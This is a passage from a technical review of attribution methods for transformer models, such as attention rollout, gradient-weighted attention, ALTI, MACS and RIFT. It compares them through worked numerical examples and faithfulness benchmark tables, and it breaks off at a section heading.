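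A small example shows how the two counts can differ so much. Suppose one component contributes +1, a thousand contribute +0.02 each, and another thousand contribute −0.02 each. The first component's contribution equals the net total of 1, but the absolute values add up to 41, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,796 components. Using the low count means assuming that the small contributions can be ignored because they cancel as a group.

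This is the most direct explanation so far of how a flaw in the links leads to a diffuse map. But Oskin counted components, not input tokens, and left a ranking by summed path influence to later work. He also found that a linear sum poorly predicts the effect of removing components. When he removed the top 4, 16 or 64, the prediction's logit (its raw score before the softmax) fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components compensated for part of the loss. Even a perfect signed sum might therefore do poorly in a test that removes tokens.

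Signed methods can also produce noise. Suppose a method divides one unit of credit in proportion to contributions of +5 and −4. The contributions add up to 1, so the shares are 5 and −4, and this amplification compounds over many layers. UNPACK limits it by requiring the divisor to be at least 80% of the sum of the absolute values. Here that minimum is 7.2, which gives shares of about 0.69 and −0.56. Chefer and colleagues found the same problem at residual connections, where relevance scores could explode while their sum stayed constant. They rescaled the scores to prevent it.

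### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), change the link weights so that they depend on the output. For each layer they compute

G = the average over heads of (∇W ⊙ W)⁺,

where W is one head's attention matrix and ∇W contains the derivative of the chosen output's score with respect to each attention weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. They start with R = I and update it from the bottom layer to the top:

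R ← R + G · R.

This is the same as multiplying R by I + G, so the method keeps the sum over all paths. The gradient depends on the target output, so the map can differ between two possible outputs for the same input. The gradient also weights the heads, which rollout treats equally. Chefer and colleagues cite evidence that heads differ in importance, so that a plain average distorts the map. With gradients, a head that barely affects the output adds little to G. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) adds that the gradient covers the nonlinear processing after each attention step, including the final classifier, while rollout leaves this processing out.

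The method only partly fixes the sign problem, because it discards negative contributions instead of subtracting them. If each of token A's two paths used attention once, A's score would fall from 1 to about 0.5, when it should be 0. The product across layers also doesn't follow the chain rule. The derivative for an attention weight in a low layer already includes the effect of the layers above it, and multiplying by those layers' matrices counts part of that effect again.

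The new weights also change the relative weight of long and short paths. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the attention values small, while the residual copy keeps a weight of one. Suppose every row of G summed to 0.01 in a model with 12 layers. Excluding the pure residual path, paths with a single attention step would then carry 95% of the remaining weight, compared with 0.29% in ordinary rollout. A gain from gradient weighting could therefore come partly from giving long paths less weight.

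In Chefer and colleagues' masking test, where lower is better, the gradient-weighted version scored 17.32 on the vision transformer from their earlier study. Rollout scored 20.05, and their earlier method, which also uses relevance scores, scored 17.03.

They also tested VisualBERT, an encoder that answers questions about images, by removing question words in order of their scores. Rollout (40.77, where lower is better) did worse than the last layer's raw attention (36.52), while the gradient-weighted sum did better than both (31.66). Combining layers hurt when the weights were raw attention and helped when they were gradient-weighted, as the rival diagnosis predicts. But Achtibat and colleagues still saw background noise in gradient-weighted maps of Mixtral, so a method that ranks inputs better doesn't necessarily produce a less diffuse map.

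Rollout produces the same map whichever output is being explained, and not everyone regards this as a defect. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps plain rollout because it stays closest to the attention matrices that route information through the model. That is reasonable for studying the routing, but it doesn't show why the model chose one answer over another.

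### The size of the value vectors

An attention weight gives the share of attention a state receives, but not how much that state adds to the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) writes what the attention block adds at position i as

the sum over all heads h and positions j of α_h(i, j) · v_h(j),

where α_h(i, j) is the attention weight and v_h(j) is the state at position j after the head's learned transformations. If two positions have the same vector v, moving attention from one to the other changes nothing. This may help explain a result that Sarpong and Commey cite, that quite different attention patterns can lead to nearly identical predictions.

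*Attention is not only a weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes multiplying each token's vector by its attention weight and measuring the length of the result. Suppose an attention sink receives 80% of a head's attention but has a vector of length 0.1, while another token receives 20% and has a vector of length 1. The weighted lengths are 0.08 and 0.2, so the sink's share falls from 80% to 29%. This addresses the collapse onto the first token, whose value vectors are unusually short.

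But a length has no direction, so vectors that point in opposite directions still cannot cancel. Ferrando and colleagues add that orientation matters because a block's transformed vectors point in more varied directions than its outputs do. They also object that a few dimensions take very large values, which dominate the Euclidean length because it squares every entry.

### ALTI and the residual connection

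Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), computes a vector T(i, j) for every pair of positions. This vector is everything state j adds to the attention block's output y_i. It accounts for all heads, their learned matrices and the scaling by layer normalization. When j = i, it also includes the residual copy. Summed over j, these vectors equal y_i, apart from constant terms.

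ALTI scores each vector by how close it comes to the output:

c(i, j) = max(0, |y_i| − |y_i − T(i, j)|), divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions.

Here |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which gives extreme dimensions less influence than squaring does. Ferrando and colleagues put each layer's scores in a matrix C and multiply the matrices as in rollout, so R = C_L · … · C₁.

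Suppose each vector is a single number, and three states contribute +3, +2 and −1 to an output of 4. Their distances from 4 are 1, 2 and 5. Subtracting each distance from 4 and replacing negative results with 0 gives numerators of 3, 2 and 0, so the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. Shares based on vector length would be 50%, 33% and 17%, which would credit the third state even though it lowered the output.

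ALTI removes some links as well as reweighting them. If every entry of T(i, j) is smaller in size than the matching entry of y_i, the numerator measures whether T(i, j) makes the output's entries larger or smaller in size overall, and it is zero if they get smaller. About half of all small vectors with random directions would therefore get no weight. ALTI then sums only over the paths that remain, so it is a less clean test of the rival diagnosis than it first appears.

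It also replaces rollout's fixed weight of one-half for the residual connection with the residual's actual contribution at each position. Herasimchyk and colleagues showed, by measuring λ, how much that alone can change a map. Ferrando and colleagues cite studies in which attention affected BERT's states fairly little compared with the residual connection.

Modarressi and colleagues developed GlobEnc at the same time. According to Ferrando and colleagues, it measures the length of each transformed vector, adds the second layer normalization, which belongs to the feed-forward part of the layer, and multiplies the resulting matrices as rollout does. It has no cut-off that sets links to zero.

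### Feed-forward networks and where heads look

Neither ALTI nor GlobEnc represents what the feed-forward network computes. The network moves nothing between positions, but it can amplify one part of a mixed state and suppress another. Rollout would leave the shares unchanged. The omitted contribution can be large. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid something can backfire, found that when the instruction succeeded, feed-forward networks contributed +9.7 to the target's logit and attention contributed −1.2.

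DecompX, a 2023 successor to GlobEnc, keeps each token's contribution to a state as a vector instead of reducing it to a length at every layer. It carries this vector through the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. Relevance propagation methods such as AttnLRP work backward from the output and, as Sarpong and Commey point out, also cover the feed-forward networks.

UNPACK divides a feed-forward network's credit among its units according to what each adds to the result. It then passes each unit's credit to the earlier components that activated it.

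Attention weights also don't show why a head attends where it does. In the "Alice and Bob" example, the heads that detect the repeated name change what the name-copying heads attend to. The second "Bob" therefore affects the answer by steering attention, although the model does not copy its content. Rollout leaves out this influence because it starts from the finished attention weights. The gradient includes it, and UNPACK tracks it by dividing credit equally between the content a head copies and the two inputs that determine its attention weights.

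### Better links with the same kind of sum

Ferrando and colleagues tested several sets of link weights on encoders, using comprehensiveness as their main measure. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over several cut-offs up to 50% of the text. A larger drop is better. These are the results for BERT, where "vector lengths" means lengths that include the residual connection and the first normalization:

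| Task | Rollout | Vector lengths | GlobEnc | ALTI | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short sentences (SST-2) | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.317 | 0.223 |
| Sentiment, film reviews (IMDB) | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.308 | 0.214 |
| Sentiment, business reviews (Yelp) | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.108 | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.372 | 0.315 |

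Integrated gradients averages gradients over inputs between a blank text and the real one. A second table in the same paper gives 0.221 for ALTI on the business reviews, still far above rollout.

Across the tests, including one each on RoBERTa and DistilBERT, ALTI scored 2.2 to 4.3 times as high as rollout, and GlobEnc scored 1.6 to 2.4 times as high as rollout. The ranking is the same on the second measure, sufficiency, where a smaller drop in probability is better. When Ferrando and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens of the short sentences, BERT's probability fell by an average of 0.270 for rollout, 0.125 for GlobEnc and 0.044 for ALTI.

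GlobEnc's improvement is the stronger evidence that link weights matter, because GlobEnc keeps every link. ALTI's further gain could come from accounting for direction or from removing links. Ferrando and colleagues ruled out the distance measure as the main reason, since ALTI still beat vector lengths in all twelve combinations of model and task when it used Euclidean distance too. They also found that adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference.

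These experiments support the rival diagnosis for encoders, where all tokens have the same number of paths. They do not test whether better links can overcome the large differences in path counts in a decoder. They also do not show whether the maps became less diffuse, because comprehensiveness depends only on the order of the scores. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the network and cannot explain each possible class separately, so its maps are still unspecific in that sense.

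### Better links or fewer paths in decoders

An all-path sum with better links can also rank tokens well in a decoder. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences by zeroing input vectors, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse. The area between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, which does not use signs, 0.066 for AttnLRP and −0.001 for a random ranking. Signs therefore added almost nothing to the ranking on ordinary text, although they mattered for telling one output from another. The comparison did not include rollout.

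Jin and colleagues' results for deeper decoders are less favourable. They computed effective resistance in two 28-layer Qwen3 models, using 192 prompts for each. For the links, they used either the usual attention weights or the norms of the local Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how one state responds to another. The correlation with closeness to the answer position was −0.96 and −0.91 in the two models with attention links, and −0.99 and −0.98 with Jacobian links, so the preference for early tokens was slightly stronger with Jacobian links.

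The Jacobian links did not predict the effects of replacing tokens either, with correlations of −0.14 and −0.02. More accurate link sizes evidently do not fix this kind of sum in a deep decoder. They did help in the four-layer pilot model, so whether they help may depend on depth.

This is only a partial test of the chain-rule argument. Jacobian norms discard the signs and directions that would let contributions cancel, and effective resistance combines links differently from the chain rule.

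Multiplying the gradient of the answer's score by the input comes closer to a full test, because the gradient sums over all paths with the correct signs. On Jin and colleagues' seven synthetic prompt sets, its correlation with the effects of replacing tokens was 0.18 to 0.33, compared with about 0.03 to 0.32 for rollout. The best single path reached 0.52 to 0.63, even though it used plain attention weights. In these decoders, using fewer paths helped much more than using exact local derivatives.

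The gradient's poor result does not prove that summing is at fault, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a word is a large change that can redirect attention. When Jin and colleagues compared the scores with measures of sensitivity to tiny changes instead, rollout matched or beat the best single path on two of the seven sets.

Links that took value-vector lengths into account did not improve the single-path method either. It worked about as well as before on the synthetic prompts and slightly worse on Wikipedia questions, where the correlations fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3 and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama. Jin and colleagues did not report rollout with value-length or Jacobian links, so they have not measured how much of rollout's own preference for early tokens would remain with better weights.

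## Filtering weak links and scoring consistent attention

Better link weights change how much each path contributes but leave most of the paths in the sum. Other methods still use attention as the link weights but delete the weak links, on the assumption that many small weights add up to noise. Jacob Gildenblat added such a filter to rollout for vision transformers, in a code repository that Ecosyste.ms' *Explainability for Vision Transformers* dates to December 2020. The discard ratio sets the share of links to delete in each layer before multiplying the matrices.

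### The discard ratio

It is unclear which links the filter deletes. Achtibat and colleagues write that Gildenblat reduced noise by filtering out "excessively strong outlier activations", but two public implementations of the discard ratio delete the weakest links. A script hosted on Hugging Face contains the comment "Drop the lowest attentions", and *AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, a software library for explaining models, deletes the lowest 90% by default.

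Both programs first merge a layer's heads into one matrix. They rank all n² entries together and set the lowest to zero, except for the class token's attention to itself. The class token is the token from which a vision transformer computes its prediction. Both programs then average the matrix with the identity matrix, as rollout does, and divide each row by its sum so that the row adds up to one again.

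The three-token decoder shows how sensitive the map can be to the ratio. Its attention matrix has nine entries, three of which are already zero because of the causal mask. These are the maps for the last position after two layers:

| Discard ratio | Attention weights deleted | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.381 | 0.342 | 0.277 |
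| 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.443 | 0.391 |
| 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A ratio of 0.6 increases token 1's lead, 0.7 puts token 2 first, and 0.8 cuts every attention link into the last position. The results would change more gradually with a larger matrix, but finding the right ratio would still take trial and error.

Discarding links also increases the residual connection's share of the new state. If a row keeps total attention s, attention's share, λ, is s/(1 + s) instead of one-half. At a ratio of 0.7, the last position keeps 0.6, so λ falls to 0.375. Any benefit from discarding links could therefore come partly from the smaller λ. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' tests, a smaller λ by itself brought rollout much closer to the average influence at each position.

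Ranking the whole matrix at once works poorly for decoders, because later positions divide their attention among more tokens and so have smaller weights. Suppose every position in a 100-token prompt attends equally to all the tokens it can see. A ratio of 0.9 would then delete every attention link into positions 46 to 100, and the map for the last position would give all its weight to the last token. Choosing a separate cut-off for each row would avoid this.

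Achtibat and colleagues found that discarding links in language models had minimal effect on rollout's heat maps. However, they may have discarded strong links rather than weak ones. They describe removing strong outliers, which fits the thresholds they searched, from 0.90 to 1, where 1 discards nothing. If so, their result shows little about removing weak links.

The two programs also let users choose how to merge the heads. If one head attends to a token with weight 0.9 and another with 0.1, the average is 0.5, the maximum 0.9 and the minimum 0.1. Both programs use the minimum by default, which keeps a strong link only if every head has it. This removes stray attention from individual heads, but it also hides useful links that appear only in a specialised head. The minimum also makes the row sums smaller, which strengthens the residual connection.

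PnPXAI's code also differs from rollout in multiplying each new layer's matrix on the right instead of the left. If the library collects the layers from the bottom up, as one would expect, this reverses the order of the product. Results reported for "rollout" may therefore come from noticeably different calculations.

### Skipping the lower layers

A filter can also remove entire layers. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) applied DecompX to vision transformers and got noisy maps when they started from the first layers. Starting later helped a great deal, but the best starting layer was hard to choose, so they added up the maps from several starting layers.

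Let M(l) be the map that an attribution method produces for the part of the model from layer l upwards. With L layers, numbered from 0, the SkipPLUS map is

M(m) + M(m + 1) + … + M(L − 1),

where m is L/2 rounded up. Mehri and colleagues call the version that starts from layer 0 PLUS. When they dropped the starting layers one at a time, the first layer and the middle layer stood out as the best places to begin.

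The top layers are part of every term, so they influence the result most. Each term scores the states that enter layer l, not the original image patches, so SkipPLUS assumes that a state halfway up the network still mostly represents the patch at its own position.

Mehri and colleagues tested the methods on three vision transformers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs for two and 2,000 bone X-rays for the third. They removed patches from the input instead of covering them with a colour. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall, and replacing rollout with PLUS or SkipPLUS improved other attention-based methods too. The tests that removed the highest-scoring patches are more informative than those that added them to an empty image. These models can recognise an image from a random selection of its patches, so even a random order did well when patches were added.

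ALTI and GlobEnc did well on text, but in the same experiments both had problems on image models. On ViT Base, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores, although ALTI was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc had a similar problem on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to multiplying many small numbers. Plain rollout cannot fail this way because its scores always add up to one, so its weak results must have another cause.

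The Hugging Face script skips layers as well. Its loop starts at the twelfth layer, and the line that would include all layers is disabled. For a 12-layer model, the map uses only the last layer's attention.

More recent methods for vision transformers use more than the size of the attention weights to choose heads or layers. *GMAR* (2025) weights the heads by gradients because plain rollout overlooks differences in their importance. *FocusViT* also uses gradients for the class being explained, and chooses how to combine layers by testing how faithful the maps are. *There is More to Attention* (2025) applies a statistical filter to the attention maps.

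### The Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score

Lan and colleagues designed the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) for decoders. Instead of summing attention over paths, it gives a high score to input tokens that receive strong attention from the output position in many layers.

MACS produces a new map for every token the model generates. For each map, it uses only one row of each attention matrix, the row for the position from which the model predicts that token. This position is the last prompt token for the first generated token, and the most recently generated token after that.

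In each head, some of this attention goes to tokens the model has already generated. MACS sums it and divides the total equally among the N input tokens. Lan and colleagues intend this to account for input tokens that influenced the output through earlier parts of the answer, but equal shares don't distinguish those tokens from the others.

MACS next takes the maximum over heads. If m′ is the strongest attention that an input token receives from any head in a layer, MACS converts it to

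m = 0.8m′ + 0.2.

The 0.2 is a floor that prevents one layer with almost no attention from reducing the final score to nearly zero. MACS then multiplies a token's values of m across all layers. Finally, it converts the products to z-scores, so a score of 2 means the token's product is two standard deviations above the mean for all input tokens.

For the last position in the three-token example, with one head and no generated tokens, the calculation is:

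| Token | Attention in each layer | With the floor | Product of two layers | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.194 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.462 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.078 | −1.03 |

MACS ranks token 2 clearly first, whereas rollout gave the three tokens almost equal scores. But MACS ignores indirect paths and treats the state at each position as if it contained only that position's own token. If token 2 attended only to token 1 in the first layer, the state at position 2 could contain mostly information from token 1, and MACS would still give token 2 the same score. Brunner and colleagues' measurements of mixing in BERT show how inaccurate this assumption can be.

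Using one row per layer keeps MACS's overhead low. On 70 news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, Llama 3.1-8B used 12% more memory with MACS than without it and generated text 24% more slowly. With rollout, it used 2.7 times as much memory and ran 59% more slowly. These averages leave out the articles on which rollout ran out of memory or took too long. Rollout would need less memory and time if it computed only the row of its product that a prediction needs.

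### Finding the answer in a passage

Lan and colleagues compared MACS with other methods on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each of the 350 was a phrase in the passage. They measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, using the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of tokens so far that belong to the answer, and recall is the share of the answer's tokens found so far. The area is 1 if all the answer tokens come first.

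They also tested faithfulness by masking up to 20% of the passage tokens so that the model could not attend to them. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in one run and the lowest-scoring tokens in another. A good ranking should produce a large difference between the runs. They compared the new answers with the original one using ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap, and also recorded perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model.

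| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness, ROUGE-L (higher is better) | Faithfulness, perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | −0.118 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | −0.126 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | −0.021 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | −0.039 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | about 0 |

MACS and AttnLRP are too close to separate on faithfulness, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Rollout does much worse. Masking its highest-scoring tokens left ROUGE-L at an average of 82% of its unmasked value, compared with 62% for MACS.

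AtMan found the answers about twice as well as rollout but did slightly worse on faithfulness. Masking AtMan's top-scoring tokens did more damage than masking rollout's, but the same was true of the lowest-scoring tokens. So a method can find the answer phrase while ranking the rest of the passage badly, which is one reason answer phrases are an incomplete standard for what a model used.

The figures for finding the answer are also higher than a user could expect. Each method produces a map at every generation step, and Lan and colleagues kept only the one that ranked the answer best. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't choose that map. Keeping the best map probably explains why random scores reached 0.113. If an answer took up three to five tokens of a 169-token passage, one random ranking would score only about 0.05 on average.

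Choosing the best step helps some methods more than others. AtMan makes a single map for the whole answer, so it has no steps to choose from. Rollout may also gain little, because its rows have become so similar that they give nearly the same map at every step. The faithfulness test is fairer in this respect because it averages each method's scores over all steps. Rollout also trails MACS by a wide margin on that test.

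In about 98% of the samples, MACS's best step came before the model began to write the answer. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a model writes "Normandy is located in France", and MACS highlights "France" in the passage before the model writes that word. They conclude that MACS detects the model retrieving the answer in advance. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the model used this attention to produce the answer.

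### Reading the ablation

Lan and colleagues changed parts of MACS one at a time and repeated the answer-finding test to find out which parts matter. In this table, α is the weight given to attention in the floor formula, m = αm′ + (1 − α), so the standard version has α = 0.8.

| Version | Finding the answer |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.601 |
| No redistribution of attention to generated tokens | 0.600 |
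| Average over heads | 0.570 |
| Minimum over heads | 0.443 |
| No floor (α = 1) | 0.546 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.599 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.599 |

Replacing the maximum over heads with the average lowers the score by only 0.031, although Lan and colleagues call the maximum critical. The maximum therefore accounts for about 7% of the 0.454 gap between MACS and rollout. Even the minimum, the default in the two vision programs, scores three times as high as rollout at finding the answer.

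Apart from the redistribution, which hardly matters, the version that averages over heads differs from rollout mainly because it has no residual term, combines the layers token by token, and ignores every path that passes through another position. Ignoring these indirect paths is the most likely reason it succeeds. That explanation would fit Liang and colleagues' finding that maps built from a single attention step preserve much more of the text's structure than full rollout.

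However, no version in the ablation isolates this. A direct test would run rollout on the same 350 questions but keep only the paths with one attention step, which amounts to averaging the output position's attention over the layers. If this did about as well as MACS, the indirect paths would be the cause of full rollout's worse results. The cause would have to be how MACS combines the layers if the restricted version did as badly as full rollout.

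The results for different floors also raise doubts about whether consistency matters. Suppose one token receives all of a head's attention in a single layer and none elsewhere, while another receives 2% in each of 32 layers. With α = 0.8, the first token scores 5 times as high as a token that gets no attention, and the second scores about 12 times as high, so MACS ranks weak but steady attention above a single strong link. With α = 0.2, the order reverses: the first token scores 1.25 times as high as a token that gets no attention, and the second 1.17 times.

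Yet the two settings find the answer equally well. At α = 0.2, the logarithm of each layer's factor is almost linear in m′, so the product ranks tokens almost exactly as summing each token's strongest attention across layers would. Lan and colleagues did not test that sum, but their figures suggest it would do about as well. The version with no floor, which requires the most consistency, does worse.

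The floor also determines how sharp a map looks. A token that receives 10% of a head's attention in each of 32 layers scores about 47,000 times as much as an unattended token with α = 0.8, but only 2.2 times as much with α = 0.2. Lan and colleagues hypothesised that MACS would produce sparser maps, but they measured only the ranking on text. On 200 photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, they saw "peaky" heat maps that covered a small part of each object. Multiplying across many layers would sharpen almost any map, so this is weak evidence that MACS gives a more selective explanation.

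### Indirect paths with other weights

The AttnLRP experiments provide a further check because they include gradient-weighted attention with and without indirect paths. Achtibat and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B for questions from SQuAD 2.0, and measured how often a method's top token belonged to the answer and how well the tokens with positive scores overlapped with the answer. They used LLaMA 2-7B to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, and measured faithfulness by replacing tokens in order of their scores, where a higher result is better.

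| Method | Top token in the answer | Overlap with the answer | Next-word faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3% | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 5% | 0.10 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last layer only | 82% | 0.72 | 2.01 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 91% | 0.40 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 | 10.93 |

Gradient-weighted rollout keeps the indirect paths but finds an answer token far more often than ordinary rollout, so indirect paths don't ruin a ranking by themselves. They may do less harm in this method because gradient weighting tends to favour short paths, or the improvement may come from better weights for individual heads and tokens.

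Combining the layers reduced the overlap with the answer from 0.72 to 0.40. This is some evidence that the sum spreads positive scores over more tokens. However, the measure counts every positive score equally, so a token with a tiny positive score in any layer can lower the overlap without making the map much harder to read.

On next-word prediction, using only the last layer was much worse than combining all layers. Direct attention may be enough when the model has to copy a phrase from a passage, but predicting ordinary text can depend on many words and on how earlier layers combined them. Lan and colleagues tested MACS's token rankings only on questions whose answers appear in the passage and on photographs of single objects. MACS could do considerably worse when the relevant information reaches the output through other positions.

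## Scoring each token by its single best path

MACS avoids adding up weak paths by leaving out every path that passes through another position. RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, includes those indirect paths. It scores each token only by its best path, so weaker paths add nothing to the score.

### Adding resistances along a path

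RIFT uses the same links as rollout, including the fixed residual weight of one-half. It treats a link of weight c as a wire with resistance 1/c, so a weak link has a high resistance. The resistance of a path is the sum of its links' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any path from that token to the answer position.

These are the six paths to the last position in the three-token decoder:

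| From token | Position between the layers | Link weights | Resistances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0.15 | 1 + 6.67 | 7.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 2.5 + 3.33 | 5.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 and 0.55 | 6.67 + 1.82 | 8.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.67 + 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.55 | 3.33 + 1.82 | 5.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.82 + 1.82 | 3.64 |

The lowest totals are 5.83, 5.00 and 3.64, so the scores are 0.171, 0.200 and 0.275. Token 2 now scores higher than token 1, because having a third path no longer raises token 1's score. Token 3 moves from last place in the rollout map to first, because its only path consists of two strong links.

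### Finding the best path in one sweep

A deep decoder has far too many paths to check individually, but a standard shortest-path method avoids this by working backward from the answer. Let B_l(j) be the lowest resistance between position j after layer l and the answer position t after the last layer, L. At the top, B_L(t) is 0 and every other position has an infinite value. Each lower layer then follows from the one above it:

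B_(l−1)(j) = the minimum over all i ≥ j of [1/c_l(i, j) + B_l(i)].

The best path from j starts with a link to some position i and continues along the best path from i, so trying each i once is enough. In the example, the values between the layers are 6.67, 3.33 and 1.82 for positions 1 to 3. For token 1, the sweep compares 1 + 6.67, 2.5 + 3.33 and 6.67 + 1.82, and keeps the second, which is the smallest.

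The sweep uses each permitted link once, so it takes on the order of L·T² operations for T tokens and L layers. A prompt of 200 tokens in a 28-layer model needs about 560,000 additions. Jin and colleagues scored every token of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. Their solver took about 73 seconds per prompt to compute attention flow on the Wikipedia questions. Replacing every token in turn took 4.4 seconds for the Qwen3 model and 11.4 seconds for Llama on a graphics processor. However, RIFT needs the attention weights of every layer, and the optimized routines that speed up attention, called fused attention kernels, do not return them.

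### Widest and most probable paths

There are other ways to decide which path is best. The widest path is the one whose weakest link has the largest weight, and that weight is its score. The most probable path is the one with the largest product of link weights. If rollout is a random walk, this is the route the walk is most likely to take.

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
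| Rollout (sum of all products) | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| Most probable path (largest product) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.303 |
| Widest path (strongest bottleneck) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| RIFT (lowest total resistance) | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.275 |

Before RIFT, Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) used the most probable path in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* to explain transformers that classify rows of a table, such as records of network connections. They set the length of each link to −ln a, where a is its attention weight, so that the shortest path has the largest product of weights. Since one group of features does not always contain all the relevant information, they removed the best starting point and searched again for the next one. They compared their explanations mainly with those of other methods, not with the effects of changing the inputs,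 so their results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

A token's path of least resistance can differ from its most probable path. Token 1's most probable path has weights of 1 and 0.15, while its path of least resistance has weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Halving a link's weight c adds 0.69 to −ln c, however weak the link already was. It adds 1/c to the resistance, which is 2 for a link of weight 0.5 and 100 for a link of weight 0.01. One very weak link therefore rules out a path under series resistance, whereas strong links elsewhere can make up for it in a product.

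This matters in deep models, where most links on a path only carry a state upward at the same position. Such a link has a weight between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much the position attends to itself. Suppose two tokens' paths both stay in place for 19 layers and then move to the answer position. One is the first token of the prompt, which can attend only to itself, so its 19 links all have a weight of 1. If the other token hardly attends to itself, its 19 links have weights close to 0.5, and their product is about 520,000 times smaller. The first token would then have the more probable path even if the answer position attended to it 100,000 times less than to the other token.

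With resistances, the same 19 links add up to 19 for the first token and about 38 for the other. That difference is small compared with the resistance of a weak move to the answer position, which is 200 if the attention weight is 0.01. RIFT's ranking therefore depends mostly on how strongly the answer position attends to each token.

### The replacement experiment

Jin and colleagues expected effective resistance, which combines all paths, to predict a token's influence. It did not in their exploratory tests, but the path of least resistance did much better. They then fixed their code, sample sizes and decision rule before measuring any effects on new prompts. To pass, RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and closeness to the answer position in every set of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval above zero each time.

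There were 576 new prompts, in nine sets of 64. The models were again three versions of Qwen3 and one of Llama 3.2, each with at most 4 billion parameters. In 448 prompts, the model had to retrieve a letter from records such as "river: M". Single-hop prompts asked for the value of one key, and two-hop prompts asked for a letter reached through an intermediate word. In first-value recall, a key appeared twice with conflicting values, and the model had to return the first. The other 128 were SQuAD questions that had one-word answers and that the model had answered correctly.

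For each prompt, they chose 12 tokens from the relevant text, competing text and filler. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind and recorded how far the model's preference for the answer moved. They did this twice per token and averaged the sizes of the two changes. The table shows the average rank correlation of each score with these effects:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer position |
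|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the nine sets and was the higher one in all 27 comparisons. A correlation of 1 was impossible because the effects are noisy. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between the two replacements.

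RIFT was especially good at separating tokens in the relevant records from the rest. Jin and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant token scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one (0.5 is chance). On the synthetic prompts, RIFT scored 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.73 for rollout and 0.43 to 0.61 for attention flow. On SQuAD, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts.

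Much of RIFT's correlation comes from this separation. On the synthetic prompts, a score that only marked the relevant tokens, using knowledge of the correct records, would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects there were small and hard to measure. In the Wikipedia results, RIFT's correlations of 0.68 and 0.67 exceeded the 0.61 and 0.60 of a score that marked the answer word and the nearby words shared with the question.

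### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

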